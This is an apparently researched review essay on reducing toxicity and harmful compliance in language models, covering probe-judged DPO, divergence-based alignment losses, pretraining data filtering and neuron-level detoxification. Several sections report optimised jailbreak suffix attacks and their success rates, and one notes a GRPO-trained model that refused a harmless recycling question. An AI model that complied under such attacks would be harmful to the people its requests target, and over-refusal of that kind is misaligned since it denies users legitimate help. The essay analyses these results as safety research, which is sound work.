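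Surprisingly, toxicity stayed easier to detect when a probe, rather than a text classifier, had chosen the preferred answers. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this is because DPO rewards the model for distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones. When a probe has chosen between the answers, DPO would therefore encourage the model to keep the features the probe reads, which a text classifier's choices would not do.

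This explanation is plausible, but the probe's influence would be indirect. In DPO, no gradient passes through the probe, and the loss includes only the text of the two answers, regardless of how they were judged. The probe can therefore affect training only through the pairs it selects. This selection may matter a good deal, because every prompt yields a pair even if none of its five answers is toxic. If each answer had an independent 23 per cent chance of being toxic, 27 per cent of prompts would have no toxic answers, and the share would be higher if some prompts provoke toxicity more than others. In pairs from these prompts, the preference reflects whatever small difference affected the judgement.

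The AUC of 0.770 could also reflect a shortage of toxic examples, or chance. With enough examples, a probe fitted to the new hidden states should do at least as well as an old one, but this one did worse than the held-out probes, which scored 0.866. It probably had too few toxic answers to learn from. If it was fitted to 500 answers, like the original probes, only about 55 of them were toxic. The run with one probe as judge had barely more toxic answers, so the shortage can't explain the whole gap between the runs, but chance might. If the AUC was measured on the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rate, its standard error is nearly 0.09.

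Each model was tested on its own answers, so the texts given to the probes also differed between runs. A model trained with Detoxify's preferences may have stopped writing blatant insults, which are the easiest to detect, leaving borderline cases that are harder for any probe to classify. Running the same toxic and non-toxic texts through all the models would show whether the hidden states themselves had changed.

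The SFT penalty probably had no effect on toxicity. The drop from 38 to 35 per cent is again a difference of three answers, and in a preliminary comparison the same training without a penalty gave 40 per cent. In that comparison, the penalty's strength, λ, was raised from 1 to 1,000 with three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity stayed between 32 and 42 per cent with no consistent trend, although a thousandfold increase should have revealed any effect.

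This failure is unsurprising because the penalty acts on hidden states for toxic comments that the model is learning to predict at the same time. The easiest way to satisfy both terms of the loss is to lower the probe's reading without changing the predictions. The gradient through the frozen probe, p(1 − p)w, is also weak for the texts with the highest toxicity readings. Wehner and Fritz believe that the readings fell while the order of toxic and non-toxic answers stayed the same, which a frozen discriminator allows. Retrained probes performed as well as before, with AUCs of 0.957 to 0.973.

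Refitting the probe after fine-tuning is a practical way to keep monitoring a model. Once refitting was possible, using ten probes brought no clear benefit. The ten probes were fitted to different samples of the same kind of answer, and all detected toxicity, but the average cosine between their weights was only 0.25. A single probe's weights are therefore a poor estimate of any single toxicity direction. An average of ten such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.44 with an eleventh, which may be why ten probes together agreed better with the held-out probes than one did.

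Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether DPO eliminated the toxic processing or only kept it out of the answers. Measurements in other DPO-trained models suggest the latter, since weights that promote toxic words survive the training. Wehner and Fritz checked for side effects only by measuring perplexity. On Wikipedia text it was about 37 after every DPO run and 34 after every SFT run, so the choice of judge or penalty did not affect general fluency. They did not test whether the models had become worse at discussing religion or writing in dialect.

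### Preference training as classification

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to explain why safe and harmful prompts form separate clusters in the hidden states of chat models. They argue that if the whole family of preference losses, including DPO, trains a language model to classify answers, its hidden states might separate as a by-product. They study the harmfulness of a request, not toxicity.

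Their argument starts from two collections of prompts with answers. D⁺ contains the answers to encourage, such as refusals of harmful requests, and D⁻ contains the answers to discourage. A divergence is a number that measures how different two such distributions are. Many divergences equal the best score that some function T can achieve if it earns points for being high on D⁺ and loses them for being high on D⁻. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

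KL(D⁺ ‖ D⁻) = max over T of { E⁺[T] − log E⁻[eᵀ] }

where E⁺ and E⁻ are averages over the two collections. If we use the model's own score r(x, y) as T and train it to maximise this expression, the result at the optimum is the divergence. Haldar and colleagues turn this into a new training method called KLDO. They also prove that two existing methods, KTO and BCO, which learn from single answers labelled good or bad, estimate other divergences in the same way. The lowest possible KTO loss is 1 minus the total variation distance, and the lowest BCO loss is log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For DPO they prove only a bound.

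If refusals make up 90 per cent of the answers to a harmful request in D⁺ and 10 per cent in D⁻, the total variation distance is 0.8. The KTO loss then can't fall below 0.2, because even the best possible classifier would sometimes misjudge which collection an answer came from.

The next step is the model that reaches the optimum. It has the form

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · h(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

where R is the probability of the answer in D⁺ divided by its probability in D⁻, h never decreases, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For BCO and KLDO, h(R) = R^(1/β). In the example R is 9 for refusing and 1/9 for complying, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 81. From such a model's answer probabilities, Haldar and colleagues prove, a Bayes classifier can always recover whether the prompt was safe or harmful.

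The mathematics of the losses is sound and useful, but it does not establish the conclusion about hidden states. The divergence between D⁺ and D⁻ is a property of the training data, so estimating it more accurately does not separate anything. The classifier in the proof works on answers, and it averages only over refusals if the prompt is harmful and only over helpful replies if it is safe. This gives it the true label in advance, so its perfect accuracy is much less impressive.

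The last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer. In the training data, the desired answer to every harmful prompt was the same sentence, beginning "I'm sorry". A model that has learned to start this way for harmful prompts and differently for safe ones must therefore separate the two to some extent in its last-layer states, whichever divergence the loss estimates.

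### How far apart the clusters are

To measure separation, Haldar and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap:

D_B = −log ∫ √(p_safe(h) · p_harmful(h)) dh

It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. They treat each cluster of last-layer states as a Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. With Σ the average of the two matrices, the distance becomes

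D_B = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ log [ |Σ| / √(|Σ₁| |Σ₂|) ]

The first term grows with the gap between the means relative to the spread, and the second grows with any difference in shape. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 apart, D_B is 16/8 = 2. Unlike a cosine, the distance does not depend on the choice of coordinates if we compute it from the full hidden states. Haldar and colleagues seem to compute it after reducing the states to two dimensions, which makes it depend partly on that choice.

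Five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters were trained with each of four methods on 628 harmful and 628 safe prompts. Each cell gives the distance, followed by the percentage of harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 2.10 | 2.91 / 6.2 | 3.71 / 13.3 | 6.50 / 4.7 | 5.75 / 10.8 |
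| Llama2-7B | 2.01 | 3.67 / 21.2 | 4.06 / 3.3 | 3.43 / 0.0 | 4.42 / 8.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.14 | 1.20 / 5.0 | 1.76 / 4.2 | 2.91 / 1.7 | 10.13 / 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 / 87.7 | 5.01 / 40.4 | 8.94 / 3.1 | 5.98 / 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 / 4.6 | 4.25 / 1.0 | 11.77 / 0.6 | 9.19 / 0.2 |

The distance grew in 19 of 20 cases, which is good evidence that preference training separates the clusters further. DPO produced the smallest distance in four of the five models. This fits the theory's prediction that the quantity DPO estimates levels off early as two distributions move apart.

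But the clusters were already well separated before preference training. If they were normally distributed with equal spread, a linear classifier could sort 93 per cent of prompts correctly at a distance of 1.14 and 98 per cent at 2.10. Preference training therefore seems to enlarge a distinction the model had already learned.

### Whether separation causes robustness

Haldar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 between the distance and attack success (p = 0.027), and the abstract of the published version calls the distance a statistically significant indicator of safety. The correlation is modest and depends on the scale. The accompanying chart uses the logarithm of attack success, whereas the raw percentages in the table give a correlation of only −0.30. The 20 trained models are variants of five originals, so they are not 20 independent observations.

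The link between cluster distance and attack success varies widely among the original models. Across the four methods, the correlation is about −0.9 for Mistral-7B and zero for Llama2-7B. Llama3.2-1B was the only model in which the method with the largest distance between clusters was also the most resistant to attack. In Llama2-7B, BCO left the clusters closest together, yet no attacks succeeded.

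A comparison of training data is closer to an experiment. For Llama3.2-1B, the team changed only the rejected answers to safe prompts, from mediocre replies to refusals, so the model had to learn when not to refuse. The examples of harmful requests stayed the same, but with all four methods the distance grew, by 15 to 133 per cent, and attack success fell by 30 to 59 per cent. This is the best evidence in the paper that a sharper distinction helps. However, a larger increase in distance didn't always come with a larger fall in attack success. KTO had the largest fall, 59 per cent, but its distance grew by only 27 per cent. The new data could have caused both effects separately.

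The follow-up paper, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward function scores them. Its method, f-GRPO, treats answers with above-average rewards as D⁺ and the rest as D⁻. A hybrid version also uses the fixed training pairs. The safety experiments had no objective reward, so they used a trained reward model.

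The association is much clearer in the many variants they tested on Qwen2.5 models. One test adds to each harmful request a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these attacks succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time against all seven variants with a distance above 12, and more than 20 per cent of the time against eight of the nine with a distance below 7.

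Some variants were exceptions, with almost the same distance but very different robustness. The last column shows attack success on SALAD, a second collection of harmful requests.

| Model and method | Divergence | Distance | Optimised attacks (%) | SALAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, f-GRPO | Pearson χ² | 6.31 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 7B, f-GRPO | Hellinger | 6.44 | 30.2 | 70.4 |
| 1.5B, hybrid | Hellinger | 12.48 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
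| 1.5B, hybrid | Kullback–Leibler | 12.42 | 46.5 | 62.7 |

A large distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting these attacks. The paper's overall robustness score can't be used to test this, because the distance itself makes up a quarter of the score. The 7B hybrid with the largest distance, 18.04, scores 81 overall, compared with 66 for the first model in the table. Without the distance component, the hybrid scores 75 and the first model scores 79.

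A model that refused every request would resist every attack without separating anything in its representations. *f-GRPO & Beyond* reports a case close to this. After training with GRPO, the standard method that f-GRPO modifies, the 1.5B model refused even a question about recycling, and its distance had fallen from 1.16 to 0.66, as one would expect. Yet the paper also reports a 98 per cent attack success rate for this model, which is hard to reconcile with blanket refusal and raises some doubt about how the attacks were scored.

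Widely separated clusters for harmful and safe requests also did not make a model better at recognising hate speech. In one test, the models classified statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The 1.5B variants scored between 44 and 51 per cent on this two-way choice, and the variant with the largest distance between clusters, 22.11, scored 48.

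Separation and robustness probably both arise because the model has learned to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones. An individual prompt's position may still affect whether an attack succeeds, since Haldar and colleagues cite earlier work that built stronger attacks by moving harmful prompts towards the safe cluster. But that work doesn't show whether the distance between the clusters matters. One could test this by training a cooperative discriminator to push the clusters apart while holding the model's ordinary answers fixed, then repeating the attacks. If they succeeded as often as before, the extra separation would be a by-product rather than a cause of robustness.

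## Experiments that vary the pretraining data

Fine-tuning starts from representations that a model mostly formed during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict general text. Developers commonly filter that text for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content and personal data from the corpus before training.

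Li and colleagues, who devised the entanglement score for attribute directions, argue that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data can make toxicity harder to suppress without side effects. A model that rarely sees such text may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with those of more common attributes, so steering against toxicity would disturb them too. To test this, they added toxic text to the data and measured how easily they could suppress toxicity afterwards.

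### A rare feature in a very small transformer

The first test trained a transformer on artificial sequences generated by three Markov chains, simple processes in which the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next. All three chains used the same four symbols, and each contributed four features. The transformer had four layers, and its hidden states had only four numbers each, so the 12 features had to overlap.

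Li and colleagues used three chains, one of which produced less data than the other two. They varied this rare chain's share of the data and trained ten transformers on each mixture. They used probe weights as the features' directions and computed each feature's entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. As the rare chain's share grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

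Even the common features, with an entanglement of 0.8, were hardly better separated than chance, since twelve random directions in four dimensions would have an average entanglement of about 0.84. The experiment suggests that scarce data makes overlap worse, but not that plentiful data gives a feature its own direction.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each proportion, with different random seeds.

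Adding 4chan data hardly changed the models' general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2 per cent without 4chan data and peaked at 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent 4chan data. Models trained on more 4chan data were more accurate when asked whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic.

The team also fitted a linear probe to each of the 384 attention heads, the parallel units within the attention layers, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human labels. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan data than in the clean model, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because the team's steering method changes only the 30 most accurate heads.

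This improvement is small, and the uncertainty is probably larger than the interval shows, because heads in the same model are not independent observations and all the probes used the same texts. The comparison also covers only the two extremes, whereas the main steering results come from the model with 10 per cent 4chan data.

Li and colleagues also looked at the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model with 25 per cent 4chan data. But the 50 tokens include "Gay" for the clean model and "Jew" and "Jews" for the model with 4chan data, so both directions may partly reflect mentions of a group.

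### Steering at equal cost

The steering method was inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads during generation. The models continued 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on ordinary web text.

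| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

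Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength, but a given strength raised the two models' loss by different amounts, so a fair comparison requires similar loss. Strong steering of the clean model gave a ToxiGen score of 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. Medium steering of the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data gave less than half that score, 8.19, at a slightly lower loss of 2.85.

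On RealToxicityPrompts, the same comparison gives 13.33 for the clean model and 14.28 for the 10 per cent model, so the 10 per cent model no longer has an advantage. It keeps some advantage with weak steering, scoring 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, while interpolating between the clean model's results gives about 24 at that loss. ToxiGen may be the easier test, because the probes for the attention heads were trained on ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions came from the same probes, they would suit ToxiGen prompts best.

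The toxicity of steered models fell until 4chan made up 10 per cent of the data and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Without steering, toxicity kept rising as the share of 4chan data grew to 20 per cent, so steering at a fixed strength may have become too weak to offset the increase. Li and colleagues chose the 10 per cent model for their main comparison because it did best in these tests, so the comparison probably overstates its performance slightly.

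### Prompting and preference training

Prompting, like steering, reduced toxicity more in the 10 per cent model than in the clean model. A prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 32.12 and left its RealToxicityPrompts score at about 31. In the 10 per cent model, the same prompt lowered the ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 29.07 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 24.84, with no change in loss.

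Preference training with DPO showed a similar pattern:

| Result after DPO | No 4chan | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 38.86 | 33.91 | 27.45 | 26.88 | 29.34 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 29.67 | 19.85 | 13.02 | 13.19 | 15.97 |
| Loss | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 2.75 |

Results began to worsen slightly later here, after 15 per cent on ToxiGen. After DPO, the 10 per cent model scored 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, less than half the clean model's 29.67, at almost the same loss. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the steering results on those prompts. The gain with supervised fine-tuning was much smaller, and the ToxiGen score fell only from 39.27 to 37.45 at best.

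Li and colleagues also attacked the models with optimised strings of characters appended to 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded against the clean model 46 per cent of the time and against the 10 per cent model 38.5 per cent of the time. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Strong steering raised the 10 per cent model's perplexity from about 14 to 25, so some attacks may have failed merely because its writing was less coherent.

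### Did toxicity become less entangled?

Li and colleagues conclude that adding toxic data to pretraining makes the representation of toxicity less entangled, but they computed the entanglement score only for the toy transformers. For Olmo, the evidence is probe accuracy and ease of steering, and neither measures entanglement. A probe can detect toxicity accurately from a direction that also encodes whether a group is mentioned. The loss on web text captures some side effects of steering, but it would barely change if a steered model stopped mentioning a religion.

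Steering raised the loss more in the 10 per cent model than in the clean model, by 0.23 compared with 0.12 at medium strength and by 0.61 compared with 0.28 at high strength. We would expect the opposite if toxicity overlapped less with other attributes in the 10 per cent model. Perhaps the same setting moves hidden states further in that model, which would explain both the larger drop in toxicity and the larger rise in loss. The results establish only that the 10 per cent model has a better trade-off between toxicity and loss, mainly on ToxiGen.

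A difference in genre could explain that trade-off more simply. C4 consists of cleaned web pages, while 4chan posts are informal and full of slang as well as more toxic. A model trained on both could learn to distinguish forum posts from web pages, with most of the toxicity confined to the posts. Steering, a polite prompt and DPO could then all reduce toxicity by making the model write less like a forum post. If so, they would also change formality, which is the kind of side effect that separation is supposed to prevent.

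Adding the same amount of harmless forum text would test this explanation, as would adding toxic text from several genres. Li and colleagues report neither control. Another useful test would be to steer each model and measure how its output changes in formality, topic and mentions of groups.

### How frequency affects linear representations

Other evidence supports the broader idea that rare things are less likely to get a linear representation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in models that already existed. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation from the subject's hidden state s to the state that predicts the object by a linear formula:

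o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W from the model's derivatives on eight examples. They then used the formula to edit a subject's hidden state and measured how often the edit changed the predicted object to one from another example, such as making the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They call this success rate causality.

Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. Average causality exceeded 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The team could follow training over time in the OLMo models, and there, at what point in training the pairs reached the count made little difference.

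This supports the premise behind adding toxic data, but only indirectly. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so something else about common facts could explain the correlation. They also left out non-factual relations, and toxicity has no subject and object whose occurrences could be counted. If a similar threshold applied to toxicity, it would be very low, at about one occurrence per five million tokens (4,000 in 20.1 billion). Filtered web text probably contains more abuse than that, so the clean Olmo model might already have passed the threshold.

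A model can also answer questions about a relation correctly without representing the relation in this linear form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but causality for that relation was 44 per cent. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. A model trained on heavily filtered text might likewise detect some abuse even if no linear edit controlled it well.

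### The case for filtering

Filtering works best when the aim is to keep specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to teach them this knowledge, over ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering did not measurably harm their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

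O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with the 4chan results. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them from the training data leaves the model without that knowledge. Toxicity is a propensity that doesn't require precise knowledge, since ordinary words are enough for an insult. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the evidence well.

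Filtering a subject out of the training data also does not always make it harder to detect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model matched the largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Yet linear probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones. After both were trained to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

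But probes in the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think that these models mainly separate familiar from unfamiliar text. That distinction would be enough to refuse everything medical, but not for finer control. It would help less with toxicity, because abusive posts consist largely of words that also appear in harmless ones. A probe can therefore detect an attribute well in a filtered model even if the model has learned very little about it.

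*IF-GUIDE* (2025) gives more direct evidence that developers can suppress toxicity without first letting a model learn it. The method estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. It reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with ordinary models, and up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. These are the best results rather than averages, but they show that limiting what a model learns from toxic text can make its output less toxic.

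Developers can also keep a harmful subject in the data without keeping the original text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several data mixtures, one of which was the raw data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after safety training and a further round of fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success (%) |
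|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0 |

The rewritten text explains why the original was harmful, and the moral education consists of articles on the same themes. Filtering alone made the model slightly more vulnerable, which agrees with Li and colleagues, but other alternatives to filtering worked much better than keeping the raw text. Explanatory rewrites seem a better way to teach a model about abuse than 4chan, because they don't also train it to write abuse. But the test used harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether rewrites would make toxicity easier to control.

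*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for adding good examples. Tice and colleagues varied what models with 6.9 billion parameters read about AI, then had them choose between acceptable and harmful actions by an AI assistant in short scenarios. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced harmful choices from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding invented accounts of well-behaved AI systems reduced them to 9 per cent. Adding accounts of badly behaved systems raised them to 51 per cent, but after safety training the model that read these accounts made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect seen with 4chan. They trained only one model per condition, so the difference may also be due to chance.

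### When safety data helps most

The timing of the data seems to matter more for behaviour than it did for the factual relations. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partially pretrained OLMo-2-1B model on a final 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO for general helpfulness then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version.

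The safety text had to come last. Lu and colleagues trained on the same safety text and web text in both orders, and refusals on one benchmark fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 when it came first. Protection almost disappeared when the final text was only about 0.01 per cent of the earlier training. The safety version also refused more harmless requests, and the two versions' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, according to a separate classifier. The extra refusals therefore don't show that the model was better at recognising harm.

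In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured hidden states as well as behaviour. They trained three models with rewrites and refusals introduced after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, using only safe text until then, and a fourth on safe text alone. In some runs they inserted a tag into harmful text. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text best when the rewrites and refusals were included from the start, especially with the tag.

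With ordinary text generation, however, the safest models were usually those whose training on safety data started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. Starting at the beginning worked best only with a search method that discards continuations likely to produce the tag. Better separation therefore helped when the generation method used it, but did not by itself make the model safer. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety data, which complicates the comparison, but Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of this data.

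## Measurements and interventions inside trained models

Researchers who work with finished models ask which parts of the network produce toxic text, and what happens to the text when they change the hidden states there. Most of the search has concentrated on the MLPs. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each with two vectors. The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i is active, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron then adds to the hidden state h:

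MLP(h) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

Here f is a fixed nonlinear function. If vᵢ points in the same direction as a token's row in the output matrix, the neuron's activity makes that token more likely.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They fitted a linear probe to last-layer hidden states for Jigsaw's comments, with 94 per cent accuracy, and picked the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's weights. One of these promoted swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". When the team decomposed the 128 vectors into their main directions, one of the first three consisted largely of sexual words about women, so toxicity and gender overlapped here too.

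Subtracting the probe's weights from the last-layer state lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting a single value vector lowered it to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208, with about the same perplexity on Wikipedia text.

Lee and colleagues then compared the model before and after DPO. The weights had hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout, and the toxic value vectors were still there. But the neurons associated with these vectors had become less active, because many small changes had shifted the hidden states away from the regions that activate them. The team concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors, and showed that reactivating them makes the model produce toxic text again.

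The toxic weights survive DPO, but the bypass is a small part of how DPO works. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested it with activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In the original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activity after DPO and left the others alone. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The table gives average toxicity on the same provocative prompts, as scored by Detoxify.

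| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across all the neurons. A neuron lowers the toxicity reading by becoming less active if its value vector points in the toxic direction, or more active if the vector points away from it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that lowered the reading into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and whether the neuron's activity was originally positive or negative. Patching all four groups came close to DPO or beat it.

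This explains less than it seems to, because the four groups contain every neuron whose change lowered the reading, which is 52 to 58 per cent of them. The patch therefore copies only the helpful half of DPO's changes. The other half probably does something useful, since the patch reduced the overlap between GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO left it at 0.195. The team's own steering method, which shifts each neuron according to the direction of its value vector, could match or beat DPO on toxicity without any training, but its overlap was also lower than DPO's in all four models.

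### From single vectors to a subspace

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

An MLP can still add toxicity after we delete its most toxic value vectors, because the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same direction. Suppose toxicity lies along (1, 0) and an MLP has the value vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If we delete the first, the other two still add up to (1.2, 0), which is purely toxic, when both are active with strength 1. A neuron with the vector (−1, 0) also adds toxicity when its activity is negative, and Duan and colleagues found many "non-toxic" vectors that promote swear words in this way. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so many combinations can produce any given direction.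 To stop an MLP from adding toxicity, we have to remove the toxic direction from all its value vectors.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) introduced ProFS, which edits a model one layer at a time to reduce toxicity. It runs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, subtracts one hidden vector from the other in each pair, and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the few directions that account for most of the differences, and ProFS removes them from that layer's MLP weights.

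On GPT-2 medium, ProFS needed as few as 50 pairs, far fewer than DPO. Swapping the labels of some pairs did not affect ProFS, whereas DPO made the model more toxic as the share of swapped pairs grew. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of one row of T, which leaves TᵀT unchanged, and TᵀT determines the directions ProFS finds. ProFS therefore does not identify which end of an axis is toxic, and it removes the whole axis.

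Duan and colleagues object that many layers represent toxicity too weakly for this to work. In Qwen3-0.6B, the top direction at layer 21 promoted swear words, but the one at layer 27 promoted "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Their method, GLOSS, therefore pools the layers:

1. Extract candidate directions at every layer in the same way as ProFS, from 500 sentence pairs.
2. Score each candidate by the share of the tokens it promotes most that appear on a list of bad words, and keep those well above average.
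3. Combine the survivors with principal component analysis into one set of perpendicular directions v₁ … vᵣ.
4. Delete these directions from the MLP output weights W of all but the early layers:

W′ = (I − P) W, with P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vᵣvᵣᵀ

The table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.392 / 11.3 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 |
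| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.292 / 9.9 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.275 / 10.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.291 / 15.2 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 |

GLOSS had the lowest toxicity of the three methods on every model, though its lead over ProFS was tiny on two of them. It also degraded the models' text more than perplexity indicates. In Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the model's text about a subject and the Wikipedia article on it fell from 0.486 to 0.378, compared with 0.432 after DPO. GLOSS needs more data than ProFS seemed to need on GPT-2. With 50 pairs, it lowered the toxicity of Qwen3-8B only to 0.428. Having Qwen3-8B check its own answers and try again if they were toxic gave a toxicity of 0.243 without editing the model.

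The best evidence that the subspace is related to toxicity comes from a control experiment, in which deleting a random subspace of the same size from Qwen3-8B left toxicity at 0.462 and raised perplexity to 13.8.

The evidence that the subspace is "global", or shared across layers, is weaker. The team added 100 times a middle-layer direction d to the average activation x at other layers, multiplied the result by the output matrix E, and found swear words at the top of the token ranking. But E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed, so the addition changes each token's score by the same amount whichever layer x comes from, and the test mostly shows which tokens d itself promotes. The cosine similarities between the layers' own directions are more informative. They were close to 1 for some neighbouring layers and much lower for others. The "global" subspace therefore seems to be a collection of several directions,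 each shared by a few layers.

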